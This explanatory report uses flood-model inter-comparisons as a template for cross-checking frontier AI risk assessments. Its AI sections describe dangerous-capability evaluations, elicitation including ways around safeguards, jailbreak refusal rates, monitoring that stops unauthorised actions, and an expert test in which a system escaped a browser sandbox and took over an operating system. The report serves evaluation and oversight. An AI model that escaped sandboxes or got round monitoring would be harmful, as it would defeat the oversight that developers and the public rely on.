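# Flood model inter-comparisons as a template for cross-checking frontier AI risk assessments

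## What are a flood model comparison and a frontier AI risk assessment?

In a flood model inter-comparison, several groups simulate the same floods under a common protocol and compare their results. A flood model is a computer program that estimates where floodwater will go, how deep it will be and how fast it will move. Planners, insurers and emergency services rely on these estimates, often for floods larger than any on record, so they can rarely check an estimate before acting on it. Comparing models from different developers gives them some indication of how much an estimate depends on the model that produced it.

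A frontier AI risk assessment is a judgement of how much danger one of the most capable AI systems poses. The company that developed the system usually makes this judgement, based on the system's safeguards, tests of what it can do, and assumptions about who might misuse it. Hydrologists and AI developers both use the word "model", but hydrologists use it for the tool that produces the estimate, while AI developers use it for the system being assessed. This report calls the first a "flood model" and the second an "AI system".

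### What a flood model takes in and puts out

A flood model needs a map of ground heights, friction values for how much roads, grass or buildings slow the water, and a forcing. The forcing is the input that drives the simulation, such as rainfall, river flow or wind. Many models divide the land into small cells and calculate, in short time steps, how much water passes from each cell to its neighbours. The output is the water's depth in each cell, and often its speed. The outline of the wet cells is the flood map that a planner sees.

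River flood models usually have two parts, as Trigg, Birch and colleagues explain in *The credibility challenge for global fluvial flood risk analysis* (2016). The first estimates how much water the river will carry in a flood of a given rarity, and the second simulates where that water goes in the channel and across the floodplain. To estimate the risk, an analyst then lays the flood map over maps of population and economic output, which adds more data and assumptions.

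A river (fluvial) flood happens when water rises over the banks after heavy rain, snowmelt or an ice jam. A coastal flood comes from the sea when tides are unusually high, and rain and onshore wind make it worse, according to *Severe Weather 101*, a guide from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory. Storm surge is the rise above the normal tide caused by a storm's wind, waves and low air pressure. It adds to the height of the tide, so in an example from the Queensland Government's *Types of flooding*, a 3-metre surge on top of a tide 2 metres above mean sea level brings the water to 5 metres above mean sea level. Coastal flood models therefore need different forcing from river models, and a group comparing flood models has to decide early which kind of flood to cover. The comparison by Trigg and colleagues covers only river floods.

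It also has to specify how rare a flood it means. The return period is the average interval between floods of at least a given size. It is another way of expressing a yearly chance, so a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has a return period of 100 years, and one with a 4% chance has a return period of 25. The chance is the same every year, as the US Geological Survey's guide *Floods* explains, so two 100-year floods can come in successive years, although the term leads people to expect a century of calm after one. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if each year is independent of the last.

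Hydrologists estimate the size of the 100-year flood from records of past peak flows. USGS gives ten years of data as the minimum and prefers many more. By the arithmetic above, a 30-year record has about a 74% chance of containing no 100-year flood, so the estimate is often an extrapolation, and one very large flood can shift it. Two groups mapping the 100-year flood on the same river may therefore disagree about its size before either simulates where the water goes.

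### Same water, different streets

*Systematic Analysis of Uncertainty in 2D Flood Inundation Models* (Willis, Wright and Sleigh, 2019) describes four sources of uncertainty. Input uncertainty includes disagreements about the amount of water and errors in the terrain data. Parameter uncertainty concerns the settings that a modeller chooses, above all friction. Another source is the data and methods used to score the results. Structural uncertainty comes from how the flood model itself is built, whatever numbers go into it. It is the hardest to study because detecting it normally requires several different programs.

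Much of it comes from how much physics the programmers kept. Flood models of this type start from the shallow water equations, one of which tracks the mass of the water and another its momentum. In one dimension the momentum equation is:

(1/A) ∂(Q²/A)/∂x + (1/A) ∂Q/∂t + g ∂y/∂x − g(S₀ − S_f) = 0

Here Q is the flow, A the area of its cross-section, y the depth, x the distance along the channel, t the time, g the acceleration due to gravity, and S₀ the slope of the bed, while S_f represents friction. The first term covers changes in the water's motion from place to place, and the second covers changes over time. Together they represent the tendency of moving water to keep moving. The third term is the push of deeper water on shallower water, and the last combines gravity's pull down the slope with the friction that opposes it. A program that drops one or both of the first two terms can run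 faster, and it may lose little accuracy on a flat floodplain where water spreads slowly.

Simplifying the equation made a considerable difference in a steep part of Glasgow, where a culvert (a covered channel for a stream) had overflowed and sent shallow, fast water through the streets. Willis and colleagues simulated the event about 3,000 times with LISFLOOD-FP, a program that offers four methods of calculating the flow. They tried each method with the same sets of inflows, friction values and building layouts, varying the inflow by up to 20% in either direction. The simplest method, which omits the first two terms of the equation, could not carry the water past a rise in the ground at the end of the main flow path, even with the extra inflow. The two methods that use the complete equation regularly flooded the area beyond the rise.

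The simplest version also gave the most consistent results. Only 8.7% of its cells were wet in some runs and dry in others, compared with 20.5% for one of the complete versions. A modeller who used only the simplest version would have reported a narrow range of results, even after varying every input, and missed the flooding on the far side of the rise. The researchers had no observations of the Glasgow flood, so they scored their runs against a much finer simulation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the versions differ than of exactly where the water went, although there is a clear physical reason to trust the fuller equation on steep ground. The four versions differed less when the researchers simulated a slow river flood at Mexborough in South Yorkshire, where the shape of the floodplain confined the water.

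A set of results like this, analysed together, is called an ensemble. Willis and colleagues calculated the share of runs in theirs that flooded each cell. An ensemble can also combine flood models from separate groups, as an inter-comparison does. Trigg and colleagues took maps of Africa from six global flood models, each run by its own developers, for return periods from 25 to 1,000 years. They then counted how many of the six models showed each patch of land as flooded, giving it a score from 0 to 6.

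### How a developer reaches a judgement about an AI system

Most large AI developers have written their procedure into a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities the company would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have frameworks too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The companies still write the frameworks themselves and revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and the following month eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*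 (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

The procedure begins with a threat scenario, an account of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm. The developer's staff usually write it with outside specialists, such as biologists or computer security experts. A scenario might rest on the assumption that novices who want to make a biological weapon fail mainly because they lack laboratory skills. If that is wrong, a test of laboratory skills will measure the wrong thing. Detailed scenarios often require sensitive information about attackers, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems from several companies. This gives governments an advantage in writing them.

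A dangerous-capability evaluation then tests whether the AI system can do what the scenario requires. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes the common designs. The simplest compares the new AI system's scores on standard question sets with those of an older system that the developer already considers safe. If the result is inconclusive, the developer can test the particular skill that experts believe holds attackers back. It can also have novices attempt a harmless version of a large part of the attack, and measure how much more often they succeed with the AI system than without it. The developer's own staff normally organise this work, with outside experts for some of it, and the Forum advises keeping the people who assess an AI system separate from those who build it. Automated tests take days,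 while studies with human participants can take weeks.

An AI system may do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, which includes better prompts, extra training, software tools, repeated attempts and ways around the safeguards. Whoever runs the test decides how much elicitation to do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the AI system to reason step by step, though it thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the system's abilities. The AI Security Institute, writing before its name changed in February 2025, said it had a long way to go before it could claim that its own testing had found the most a motivated attacker could achieve. Testers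 can also overestimate an AI system's abilities, because tuning their methods on the same tasks they later score makes the results too high.

The developer next compares the evidence with a threshold, the level of capability at which its framework requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for capabilities that could open new ones. In cybersecurity, an AI system is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

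OpenAI applied this definition to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of that material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

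That conclusion is plausible, and if it is wrong, it is too cautious. But it rested on someone's judgment, rather than a test score, that success against these targets amounted to success against "many" critical systems. Anthropic made a similar judgment in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

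A system that crosses a threshold can still be released, but OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical systems, this requirement also applies during development. For Astra, the company strengthened the training to refuse harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions and restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement in one layer of protection, but the likelihood of a serious attack also depends on the other layers and on how hard attackers try. The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal group of company leaders, reviews whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable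 and released Astra on September 3, 2026.

When a developer releases an AI system, it normally publishes a system card, which reports the evaluations, their results and the safeguards. In late September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the evaluations in its Astra card (2026) and added results for the new versions. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all the AI systems it has deployed, and its policy provides for external review of these reports.

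Outsiders take part in this process, with differing degrees of access. The AI Security Institute has tested AI systems before their release and sees independent verification of companies' claims as part of its role, but it considered the science too young for such tests to certify that a system is safe. In most cases, one company still chooses the threat scenario and the tests, decides how much effort to put into elicitation, and interprets the threshold. It can repeat its evaluations and get steady results, as the simplest flood model did in Glasgow, without learning whether a different team would have found something else. Could comparing several assessments of the same AI system expose errors that one developer's own assessment doesn't reveal?

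## How are flood models compared when developers run their own?

Flood scientists face a similar difficulty, because the people who know a flood model best are usually the ones who built it. They have still compared models, with developers running their own software or belonging to the team that judged it. The organisers made these comparisons informative by controlling other parts of the exercise. In England they fixed the test cases, in the Gulf of Mexico they gave several models the same inputs, and a team in Potsdam working on global river floods swapped individual parts of the calculation.

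### Fixed test cases in England

The Environment Agency, a public body that manages flood risk in England, and its consultants rely on many flood models. The agency wanted evidence that these models could predict the quantities its decisions depend on, so it commissioned Heriot-Watt University to compare them. *Benchmarking the latest generation of 2D hydraulic modelling packages* (Néelz and Pender, 2013) reports the second round of this work, which replaced the results of a first round published in 2010.

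The university designed a set of test cases and in 2009 invited every developer of two-dimensional flood software used in the UK to try them. Developers ran the tests at their own cost and submitted 14 sets of results. A second open invitation in 2011 brought in 15 more, nine of which replaced earlier submissions. Developers chose to keep four results from the first round, so the final comparison covers 19 flood models.

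There were eight tests, two of them in two versions. For each test, the developers received the ground heights, the inflow over time, a friction value, a grid size and a list of points at which to report the water's level or speed. Néelz and Pender specified the tests this tightly because they wanted the results to reflect the software and not the user's skill.

In one test, water runs down a gentle slope into a hollow, with a hump 25 centimetres high and a second hollow beyond it. There is just enough water to fill the first hollow. If a flood model accounts fully for momentum, some of the water will go over the hump into the second hollow. Nearly all the models that solve the complete shallow water equations showed this, and the level in the second hollow rose by about 5 or 6 centimetres. The developers of the simplified models did not submit results because their equations could not reproduce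 the effect. An invented landscape like this can isolate one piece of physics, which is rarely possible with a real flood.

The models agreed closely in most of the simple tests. In a test with 16 shallow hollows, the models that solve the complete equations predicted very similar final water levels, although their developers had used a wide variety of numerical methods. Néelz and Pender took this as grounds for high confidence in the accuracy of the results. The agreement is good evidence that the programs solve the equations correctly, but only measurements can show whether the equations and the data describe an actual flood.

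Only one test used measurements, taken from a laboratory dam break at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. The models reproduced the water level upstream of the dam to within about 10%, but none consistently matched the complicated flow around a building downstream. Néelz and Pender recommended dropping the test because the match was good at some points and poor at others, so they could not draw conclusions about which models were suitable for full-scale floods. Their reasoning is understandable, but dropping the test would leave the benchmark without a reference observation, meaning an independent record of what happened. They suggested looking into data from a 2007 flood in Merewether, Australia, as a possible addition.

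The results diverged more in the realistic tests. When the developers simulated shallow water in city streets, their predictions of its peak speed differed by up to 100%, even among models that solve the complete equations. Most of these models still agreed on peak water levels to within a few centimetres. Part of the difference in speed arose because the developers received ground heights at half-metre intervals and had to convert them to a 2-metre grid. Their methods gave heights that typically differed by 5 to 10 centimetres at the points where they reported results, and in some places the water was no deeper than that.

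A test on the River Severn left more to the developers, who had to choose how to represent water spilling over the banks and through openings in the embankments. The models' predictions of when the flood would arrive differed by up to three hours at some points. Some developers had also misapplied the data, so Néelz and Pender could not attribute all of the disagreement to the software. They recommended clearer instructions and a warning that the organisers would reject results from anyone who did not follow them.

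Only seven of the 19 models took part in the Severn test. Néelz and Pender published a table of all the skipped tests, with each developer's reason. Most of the 12 absent models could not yet link a river channel to a floodplain, while the LISFLOOD-FP team said it lacked the resources to run the test in time. For other tests, several developers said their model was unlikely to produce useful results. Readers cannot verify these reasons, but they can see which results are missing, and a developer's admission that a model is unsuitable for dam breaks is useful to anyone considering it for that purpose.

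### Shared inputs in the Gulf of Mexico

Groups that simulate storm surge normally use their own seabed maps, friction values and wind estimates, so a difference between their results could come from any of these. Kerr, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *U.S. IOOS coastal and ocean modeling testbed*, removed most of these differences in inputs when they compared three widely used surge models, ADCIRC, FVCOM and SELFE. They simulated Hurricanes Rita (2005) and Ike (2008), which struck the coast of Louisiana and Texas.

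The team first built a common mesh, a network of triangles that covers the Gulf of Mexico and the low-lying land of Louisiana and Texas. It has about 418,000 points, widely spaced in open water and much closer together in rivers and near the coast. The team then gave each model the same friction values and the same forcing, which included winds and air pressure reconstructed from aircraft, buoy, radar and satellite data. It chose these two hurricanes partly because instruments had recorded their waves and water levels in detail. It also checked the models' tides against data from 59 stations.

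Under these conditions the three models performed with similar skill. They solve the equations by different numerical methods, so the choice among these methods seems to have mattered little for these storms. The comparison is a weaker test of the inputs, because all three models used the same ones. FVCOM and SELFE lacked ADCIRC's detailed method of adjusting the wind for trees and rough ground, so the team supplied them with the wind's drag on the water from an ADCIRC simulation. If ADCIRC's treatment of wind were wrong, all three models would contain the mistake. Comparing them with each other would not reveal it, but comparing them with measurements from the storms might.

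The team also made compromises to put the models on equal terms. Only ADCIRC could represent levees as barriers inside the mesh, so the team removed the levees from all the models. This made the comparison fairer but less like the situation a forecaster in New Orleans would face. SELFE needed a larger mesh, extending into the Atlantic, because it would otherwise have depended on another model for the currents at the edge of the Gulf. Some models had a built-in lower limit on friction at the seabed, which the team removed so that Ike's early surge could develop. The modellers already knew what Ike had done, so their success with it is weaker evidence of how well the models would predict an unfamiliar storm.

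That early surge was the most difficult part of the exercise for SLOSH, the official forecasting model of the US National Weather Service. In the 36 hours before Ike reached land, winds blowing along the shore drove a strong current that raised the water at the coast, by up to 2 metres in coastal lakes and bays. Kerr and colleagues gave SLOSH the same wind and pressure data as the other models, but it kept its own friction formula and grids. On the local grids that forecasters normally used, it failed to reproduce the early surge.

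A local grid covers only a limited stretch of coast and sea, but this surge developed over a much larger area. To test the effect of grid size, the team also ran SLOSH on a grid covering most of the Gulf. Near the shore, this grid's cells were 4 to 6 kilometres across, compared with mostly 1 to 2 kilometres on the local grids, so the grids differed in detail as well as size. SLOSH also omits tides and one of the terms in the momentum equation. Kerr and colleagues concluded that a combination of coarse grids, missing physics and the friction formula might explain SLOSH's shortcomings. They could rule out the weather, because SLOSH was given the same weather as the other models, but not these other explanations.

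ADCIRC's developers and National Weather Service staff helped write the paper. The developers therefore helped to judge their own model, and the Weather Service staff helped to report the failure of SLOSH, which their agency depended on. Similar exercises are still rare for compound floods, in which rain, rivers and the sea act together.

### Exchanging parts of the calculation

Researchers can find out which part of a calculation causes a difference by combining every version of one part with every version of another. Mester, Willner and colleagues (2021) used this crossed design for river floods around the world in *Evaluation of river flood extent simulated with multiple global hydrological models*. In their calculation, a climate dataset supplies the past weather, a hydrological model estimates how much of the rain and snow runs off the land, and a flood model uses this runoff as input.

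The team kept the same flood model, CaMa-Flood, throughout. It combined 11 hydrological models with three climate datasets, which gave 33 versions of the calculation, and compared the results with satellite images of eight floods on four continents. The main score was the critical success index:

CSI = area flooded in both the simulation and the image ÷ area flooded in either

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Suppose a simulation and an image each show 100 square kilometres of flooding, and 60 of those overlap. Together they cover 140 square kilometres, so the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. This is close to the study's median score, which was 0.42, 0.43 or 0.44 depending on the climate dataset.

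The choice of dataset mattered more for individual floods than those medians suggest. For the 2007 flood at Chemba in Mozambique, a hydrological model called MATSIRO scored zero with a climate dataset called PGFv2, though not with the other two. A researcher who used only one dataset would have either thought MATSIRO useless there or missed the problem, depending on the dataset. In Huainan, China, MATSIRO had the best score of all 11 hydrological models with every dataset, and every model did better with PGFv2 than with the other two. Mester and colleagues concluded that the effects of the choice of hydrological model and the choice of climate dataset depend on each other. They could not have established this by changing only one choice at a time from a single starting point.

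Mester and colleagues also tested the effect of flood defences, which the standard runs left out. When they added the protection levels listed in a global database, much of the simulated flooding disappeared, and only four of the 33 versions still reproduced the flood at Chemba. The database may overstate the protection in some places, but the team thinks it more likely that many versions produce large floods too often. A rare flood then looks common enough for the defences to hold it back. This error did not show in the standard runs because they counted the flooded land without considering how rare the flood was.

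The experiment used only one flood model, CaMa-Flood, so it could not measure how much that model's structure affected the results. Scores for different floods are also hard to compare. In Mozambique and Nigeria, the team scored only the area close to the observed flood, so flooding wrongly predicted farther away did not reduce the score.

Unlike in the other two experiments, the Potsdam team itself ran the flood model, CaMa-Flood, which another researcher had developed. Its input came from hydrological models that had all followed a common protocol. A crossed design is possible only if the parts are available separately and fit together. Hoch and Trigg (2019) report in *Advancing global flood hazard simulations by improving comparability, benchmarking, and integration* that this is uncommon among global flood models. None of the six leading models they examined had a standard interface for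 exchanging data with another program while running.

### What kept the developers in check

The Environment Agency's benchmark produced useful results even though only the development teams ran the models. One reason is that the tests were fixed and public, so the analysts could find some errors from the submitted figures alone. In the test with 16 hollows, for example, most developers reported that almost exactly 97,200 cubic metres of water was left at the end. The developer of Flowroute-i reported about 95,600, so its program had evidently lost some of the water, though not enough to noticeably affect the other results. In the Severn test, water at one location should have settled at about 12.13 metres, the height of the lowest point on the riverbank. One submission was half a metre too high, and Néelz and Pender suspected that its developer had entered the data in too little detail.

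The developers also knew that their results would appear on the same graphs as their competitors'. When a model's line differed from the others, its developer often explained why in their comments. Flowroute-i's developer disclosed that it had used three times the specified friction in the hump test to keep the program stable, and that this would let less water over the hump. Public comparison may also have encouraged improvements. TUFLOW's developer said that the model's 2012 release had fixed problems with the dam-failure test identified in the 2010 report. But a developer who knows a test in advance can adjust the software to pass it, and the instructions for some of the tests stated what the water was expected to do.

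Heriot-Watt analysed the results and wrote the conclusions, but it was not fully independent of the developers. The university had amended the draft tests in consultation with them, and had developed one of the models, RFSM EDA, with the research company HR Wallingford. HR Wallingford also suggested the scheme that Néelz and Pender used to group the models by the equations they solve. These ties do not seem to have protected RFSM EDA from criticism. Its developers had run the dam-failure test on a much coarser grid than the instructions specified, and in its results the flood travelled down the valley too fast. They commented that this would not happen in "common floodplain topography". Néelz and Pender replied in print that the test used the terrain of a real valley, similar to those where dams might be built. It is harder to know whether the consultation made any of the tests easier for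 the participants.

The developers supplied the files, and the university plotted and interpreted them. The procedure that Néelz and Pender describe does not include re-running the submitted simulations, so the benchmark was better suited to finding honest mistakes and weak methods than to detecting a developer who reported false results. BMT, the company behind TUFLOW, later repeated the tests with newer versions of its own software. Smith, Syme and Gao (2019) present the results in *UK Environment Agency 2D Hydraulic Model Benchmark Tests*, but their graphs show only TUFLOW products, so readers have to consult the 2013 report for competitors' results. They also note that the official report had not been updated as of 2017. It is unclear whether an independent group has ever reproduced the developers' submissions.

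Néelz and Pender proposed moving future rounds to a website that would show the range of existing results for each test, so developers could see immediately where their own fell. In return, developers would have to publish a completed disclosure template listing the equations, numerical methods and assumptions in their software. This would help outsiders understand why a result differed from the rest, although it would not prove that the developer had run the test as described.

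Hoch and Trigg later made a more ambitious proposal for global flood models. They had found that developers tested their models on different rivers, in different years and against different kinds of data. Each model could therefore pass its own tests, and users might wrongly conclude that all the models were equally good, even though the comparison of six models in Africa, which Trigg had led, found large disagreements. Under the proposal, a neutral institution would give every developer the same forcing data. Developers would still run their own models, then upload the results to a central system that would score them against reference observations. The system would also store the results by version number so that users could see whether a new release had improved.

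This would mean that developers no longer chose the test or scored the results themselves, and it would make it easier to tell whether a disagreement came from the forcing or the model. It would also cost money and require developers and users to agree on which rivers and scores to use. Hoch and Trigg expected companies that sell flood models to be reluctant, and suggested letting them take part without making their results public. More companies might then join, but those that kept their results private would not face the pressure of being publicly compared with their competitors.

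## What did comparing global flood models reveal?

Hoch and Trigg's proposal grew out of an earlier comparison with a much looser design. In 2016, Trigg and colleagues compared six global flood models for the whole of Africa, without common inputs or a set test case. Each modelling group submitted flood maps made with its own climate or river data, its own method of simulating how water spreads and its own rule about which rivers to include. Differences between the maps could come from any of these choices, so they were hard to explain. But the design also put the researchers in the position of a planner or insurer who has to pick one of the maps.

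A global flood model applies one method to the whole world, so it can produce a map for a country that has never had one. By the mid-2010s people were using such maps as soon as they became available, although the developers had done only limited testing. Checks against more detailed flood maps suggested that the models typically captured two thirds to three quarters of the area at risk. In 2014 members of the Global Flood Partnership, a network of developers and users, agreed to start comparing the models. They began with Africa because it is large, lacks flood maps and was the least commercially sensitive choice.

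### Six maps of one continent

Four of the models start from a reconstruction of past weather and calculate how much water reaches the rivers. The other two use measurements from several thousand river gauges, both directly and to estimate floods on similar rivers without gauges. The models then spread the water over the land in different ways, although all six take ground heights from the same Space Shuttle survey.

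| Flood model | Main source of river flows | How it spreads the water | Cell size of its maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMa-UT | Climate data | Fills each section of floodplain to a calculated level | About 540 m |
| ECMWF (a European weather centre) | Climate data | Same method as CaMa-UT | About 540 m |
| GLOFRIS | Climate data | Shares out the volume of floodwater over the land | About 900 m |
| JRC (the European Commission's research centre) | Climate data | Simulates the movement of the water | About 900 m |
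| SSBN (later renamed Fathom) | River gauges | Simulates the movement of the water | About 90 m |
| CIMA-UNEP | River gauges, with some simulation | Calculates a water level at points along the river | About 90 m |

Trigg and colleagues, who included developers of all six models, reduced each map to wet and dry cells and counted any depth above zero as wet. They then stacked the maps for each of the five return periods and calculated a model agreement index (MAI), which runs from 0 to 1:

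MAI = [ Σ (i/N) × aᵢ ] ÷ A, summed from i = 2 to i = N

N is the number of models, aᵢ is the area that exactly i of them show as flooded, and A is the area that at least one of them shows as flooded. Suppose three models together show 100 square kilometres as flooded, of which 50 are flooded in only one model, 30 in two, and 20 in all three. The 30 square kilometres count for two thirds of their area and the 20 count in full, so the index is (20 + 20)/100, or 0.40. The 50 square kilometres lower the index because they add to A but not to the sum.

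The index ignores land that every model leaves dry. Otherwise the dry land, which makes up about 90% of the total, would create a false impression of agreement. Two maps that each flooded a random tenth of a continent would agree about 82% of it, almost entirely because both left most of it dry. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares two maps at a time and corrects for agreement by chance:

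kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of land on which the two maps agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the two maps in the example agreed on 90% of the continent instead of 82%, kappa would be 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Still, only half of the area flooded on each map would also be flooded on the other.

For Africa, the agreement index was 0.29 and the average kappa was 0.43. The models showed between 3% and 8.3% of the continent under water in a 25-year flood, and between 4.2% and 10.5% in a 1,000-year flood. The most extensive 25-year map therefore covered about twice as much land as the least extensive map of the much rarer 1,000-year flood. In most models, the flooded area changed little between return periods, so a planner's choice of model could matter more than the choice of which flood to plan for.

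Models that flooded similar total areas could also flood different places. SSBN and ECMWF both flooded just over 10% of Africa in the 1,000-year flood, but their figures for total population exposure differed by 6.5%, partly because SSBN included smaller rivers. In Egypt, the share of economic output exposed to the 100-year flood ranged across models from about 1% to 50%. About 95% of Egyptians live along the Nile, half of them in its delta, where the river divides into several channels. The models handled this division differently, so they flooded different parts of the country's most crowded land.

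The maps differed most in deltas, drylands and large wetlands. In drylands, some models leave out evaporation and seepage into the ground, and some developers remove flooding from arid areas after the simulation. In large wetlands such as those along the Congo, the models have difficulty representing how the river connects with its floodplain, and vegetation distorts the measured ground heights. The maps agreed best where high ground confines the water beside a large river, as it does near where the Niger and the Benue meet in Nigeria.

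Trigg and colleagues then plotted each country's agreement index against the share of its population exposed to flooding. Western Sahara had low agreement, but few people there live in the areas that any model floods. Egypt had both low agreement and high exposure, which makes it a better place to spend money on improving the models. South Sudan also had high exposure, but the models agreed more closely there because all of them identified the vast Sudd wetland.

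### Tracing a disagreement to its source

The CaMa-UT and ECMWF models use the same hydraulic core, which simulates how water moves along rivers and over floodplains, and both leave out rivers below the same size. Yet CaMa-UT predicted flooding across only half as much of Africa as ECMWF did. The difference had to come from an earlier stage of the calculation, either the climate data or the land model that converts rainfall into runoff.

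The comparison could not separate the effects of these two, because the groups had used different versions of both. Trigg and colleagues suspected the rainfall data, since earlier research had found large errors over West Africa in the dataset used for the ECMWF map. Mester and colleagues later ran every hydrological model on every climate dataset, a design better suited to separating the two effects.

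Other researchers have since confirmed that runoff matters a great deal. Boulange, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ERA5-Land and ISIMIP3 Runoff Forcing*, cite an estimate that the choice of runoff data accounts for up to 80% of the uncertainty in flood depth. They ran CaMa-Flood, the program behind CaMa-UT, with runoff from a newer weather reconstruction and from nine hydrological models, and compared the resulting river flows with records from 5,071 gauges. Finding the source of the disagreement had not given researchers one runoff dataset that was best for every purpose. The weather reconstruction reproduced daily flows better but tended to exaggerate drying over the decades, while the nine-model ensemble gave more realistic long-term trends.

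### Scoring the maps against real floods

The maps of Africa showed how much the models differed, but not which came closest to a real flood. *A first collective validation of global fluvial flood models for major floods* (Bernhofen, Whyman and colleagues, 2018) compared the same six models with satellite images of floods in three areas. Two were around Lokoja and Idah in Nigeria, where floods in 2012 affected almost four million people nationwide. The third was around Chemba in Mozambique, which flooded in 2007.

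Developers again supplied the maps and were among the authors, but Bernhofen, then a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, carried out the analysis. Fathom, the company behind the SSBN model, paid for part of the work. Its model did well but did not come first, so there is no obvious sign that the funding influenced the ranking.

The main score was the critical success index (CSI), a measure of overlap that Mester and colleagues later applied to some of the same floods. The score falls when a model misses flooded land or marks land as flooded that the image shows as dry. Averaged over the three areas, the models' 25-year maps scored from 0.45 for GLOFRIS to 0.70 for JRC. Bernhofen and colleagues describe scores above 0.7 as good and below 0.5 as poor. Most models did best at Lokoja, where the floodplain is narrow, and GLOFRIS missed large parts of the flood on the wide, flat plain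 at Idah.

A single score may not show what kind of error a model makes, so the researchers also measured how much of the observed flood each model captured and whether it predicted too much flooding overall. ECMWF captured 96% of the observed flooding on average, but its predicted flood area was 44% too large. An emergency planner might accept those false alarms to miss very little flooding, but an insurer setting prices might not.

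None of the models had simulated these particular floods, so the researchers compared the images with general maps of the 25-year and 100-year floods. They chose those two sizes because news reports had described both events as roughly 50-year floods, without explaining where that figure came from. A model could therefore lose points because the real flood was larger or smaller than the one on its map. When the researchers switched from the 25-year to the 100-year maps, CaMa-UT's average score rose by 19% and JRC's by 0.1%. JRC still came first, which makes its lead more convincing.

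The switch also provided a rough check on the models' inputs. Both gauge-based models flooded too little land on their 25-year maps and too much on their 100-year maps, as expected if the real floods had a return period of about 50 years. Three of the four climate-based models erred in the same direction on both maps. At Chemba, ECMWF had one of the highest scores and CaMa-UT the lowest, although they share a hydraulic core. This again suggested that the difference came from the amount of water going into the models.

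The choice of areas limits how far these scores apply. Bernhofen and colleagues picked rivers large enough for every model to represent, and avoided deltas because the models did not include flooding from the sea. These were reasonable conditions for a fair test, but they excluded the setting where the Egyptian estimates had diverged widely. A good score at Lokoja is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable in the Nile delta.

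### Did combining the models help?

Combining several models might cancel out some of their individual errors. Bernhofen and colleagues first tested a map that stacked all six models. It scored best when they counted a cell as flooded if at least two or three models predicted flooding there. The area that all six predicted would flood contained only 36% of the observed flooding, so a planner who required unanimity would have missed most of it.

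They then built an ensemble from three models. To choose them, they took each model's average critical success index and subtracted a penalty for flooding too much or too little land:

ensemble score = average CSI − 0.2 × |average bias|

The researchers combined the flooded areas from the three best-performing models, JRC, CIMA-UNEP and SSBN, into one map. The combined map scored about the same as JRC alone, and JRC did better at Lokoja and Idah. The combined map showed too much land as flooded, which lowered its score more than the extra flooding it captured raised it.

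The researchers chose the ensemble's members using the same floods they later scored it on. This should have given the ensemble an advantage, so its failure to beat JRC is evidence against this way of combining maps. But the comparison also favored JRC, because nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would be the best single model. A fairer test would choose both the ensemble and the single model on one set of floods and score them on another. Bernhofen and colleagues still saw a use for ensembles in places without observations, where a user would otherwise have to guess which model is best.

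### Two satellite records of one flood

These scores are based on the assumption that the satellite images are correct. Bernhofen and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing their Dartmouth Flood Observatory images with a second satellite database of the same floods. The two records matched closely in Nigeria, with a critical success index of 0.88 at Lokoja and 0.89 at Idah. At Chemba the index was only 0.37, and the Dartmouth record showed more than twice as much flooded land as the other.

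A flood model that reproduced one of the Chemba records perfectly would therefore score 0.37 against the other, which is lower than the worst model's average in the main test. The ranking at Chemba might have been different if the researchers had started with the second database. The Nigerian results are more secure in this respect, although two satellite records can both miss the same water. Clouds block ordinary satellite images, vegetation interferes with radar, and the databases handle these problems differently.

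A larger comparison in Europe found similar problems. *Mapping uncertainty in flood impacts* (Scarpellini, Ficchì and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated river floods with satellite radar images and a database of reported damage. The radar images tended to miss small and brief floods, especially in towns, while the reports covered only some of the damaging floods and were skewed towards populated regions. The simulations tended to flood too much land. The paper concluded that none of the three could serve as the truth for the whole continent.

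Simulated damage also depends strongly on assumptions about flood defences. For 1992 to 2024, the simulated total was about €568 billion with one database of protection levels, €1,712 billion with another and €2,696 billion with no defences. Reported losses were between €210 billion and €335 billion, depending on the source. Unreported damage may explain part of the gap between simulations and reports, but it cannot explain the threefold difference between the totals from the two databases.

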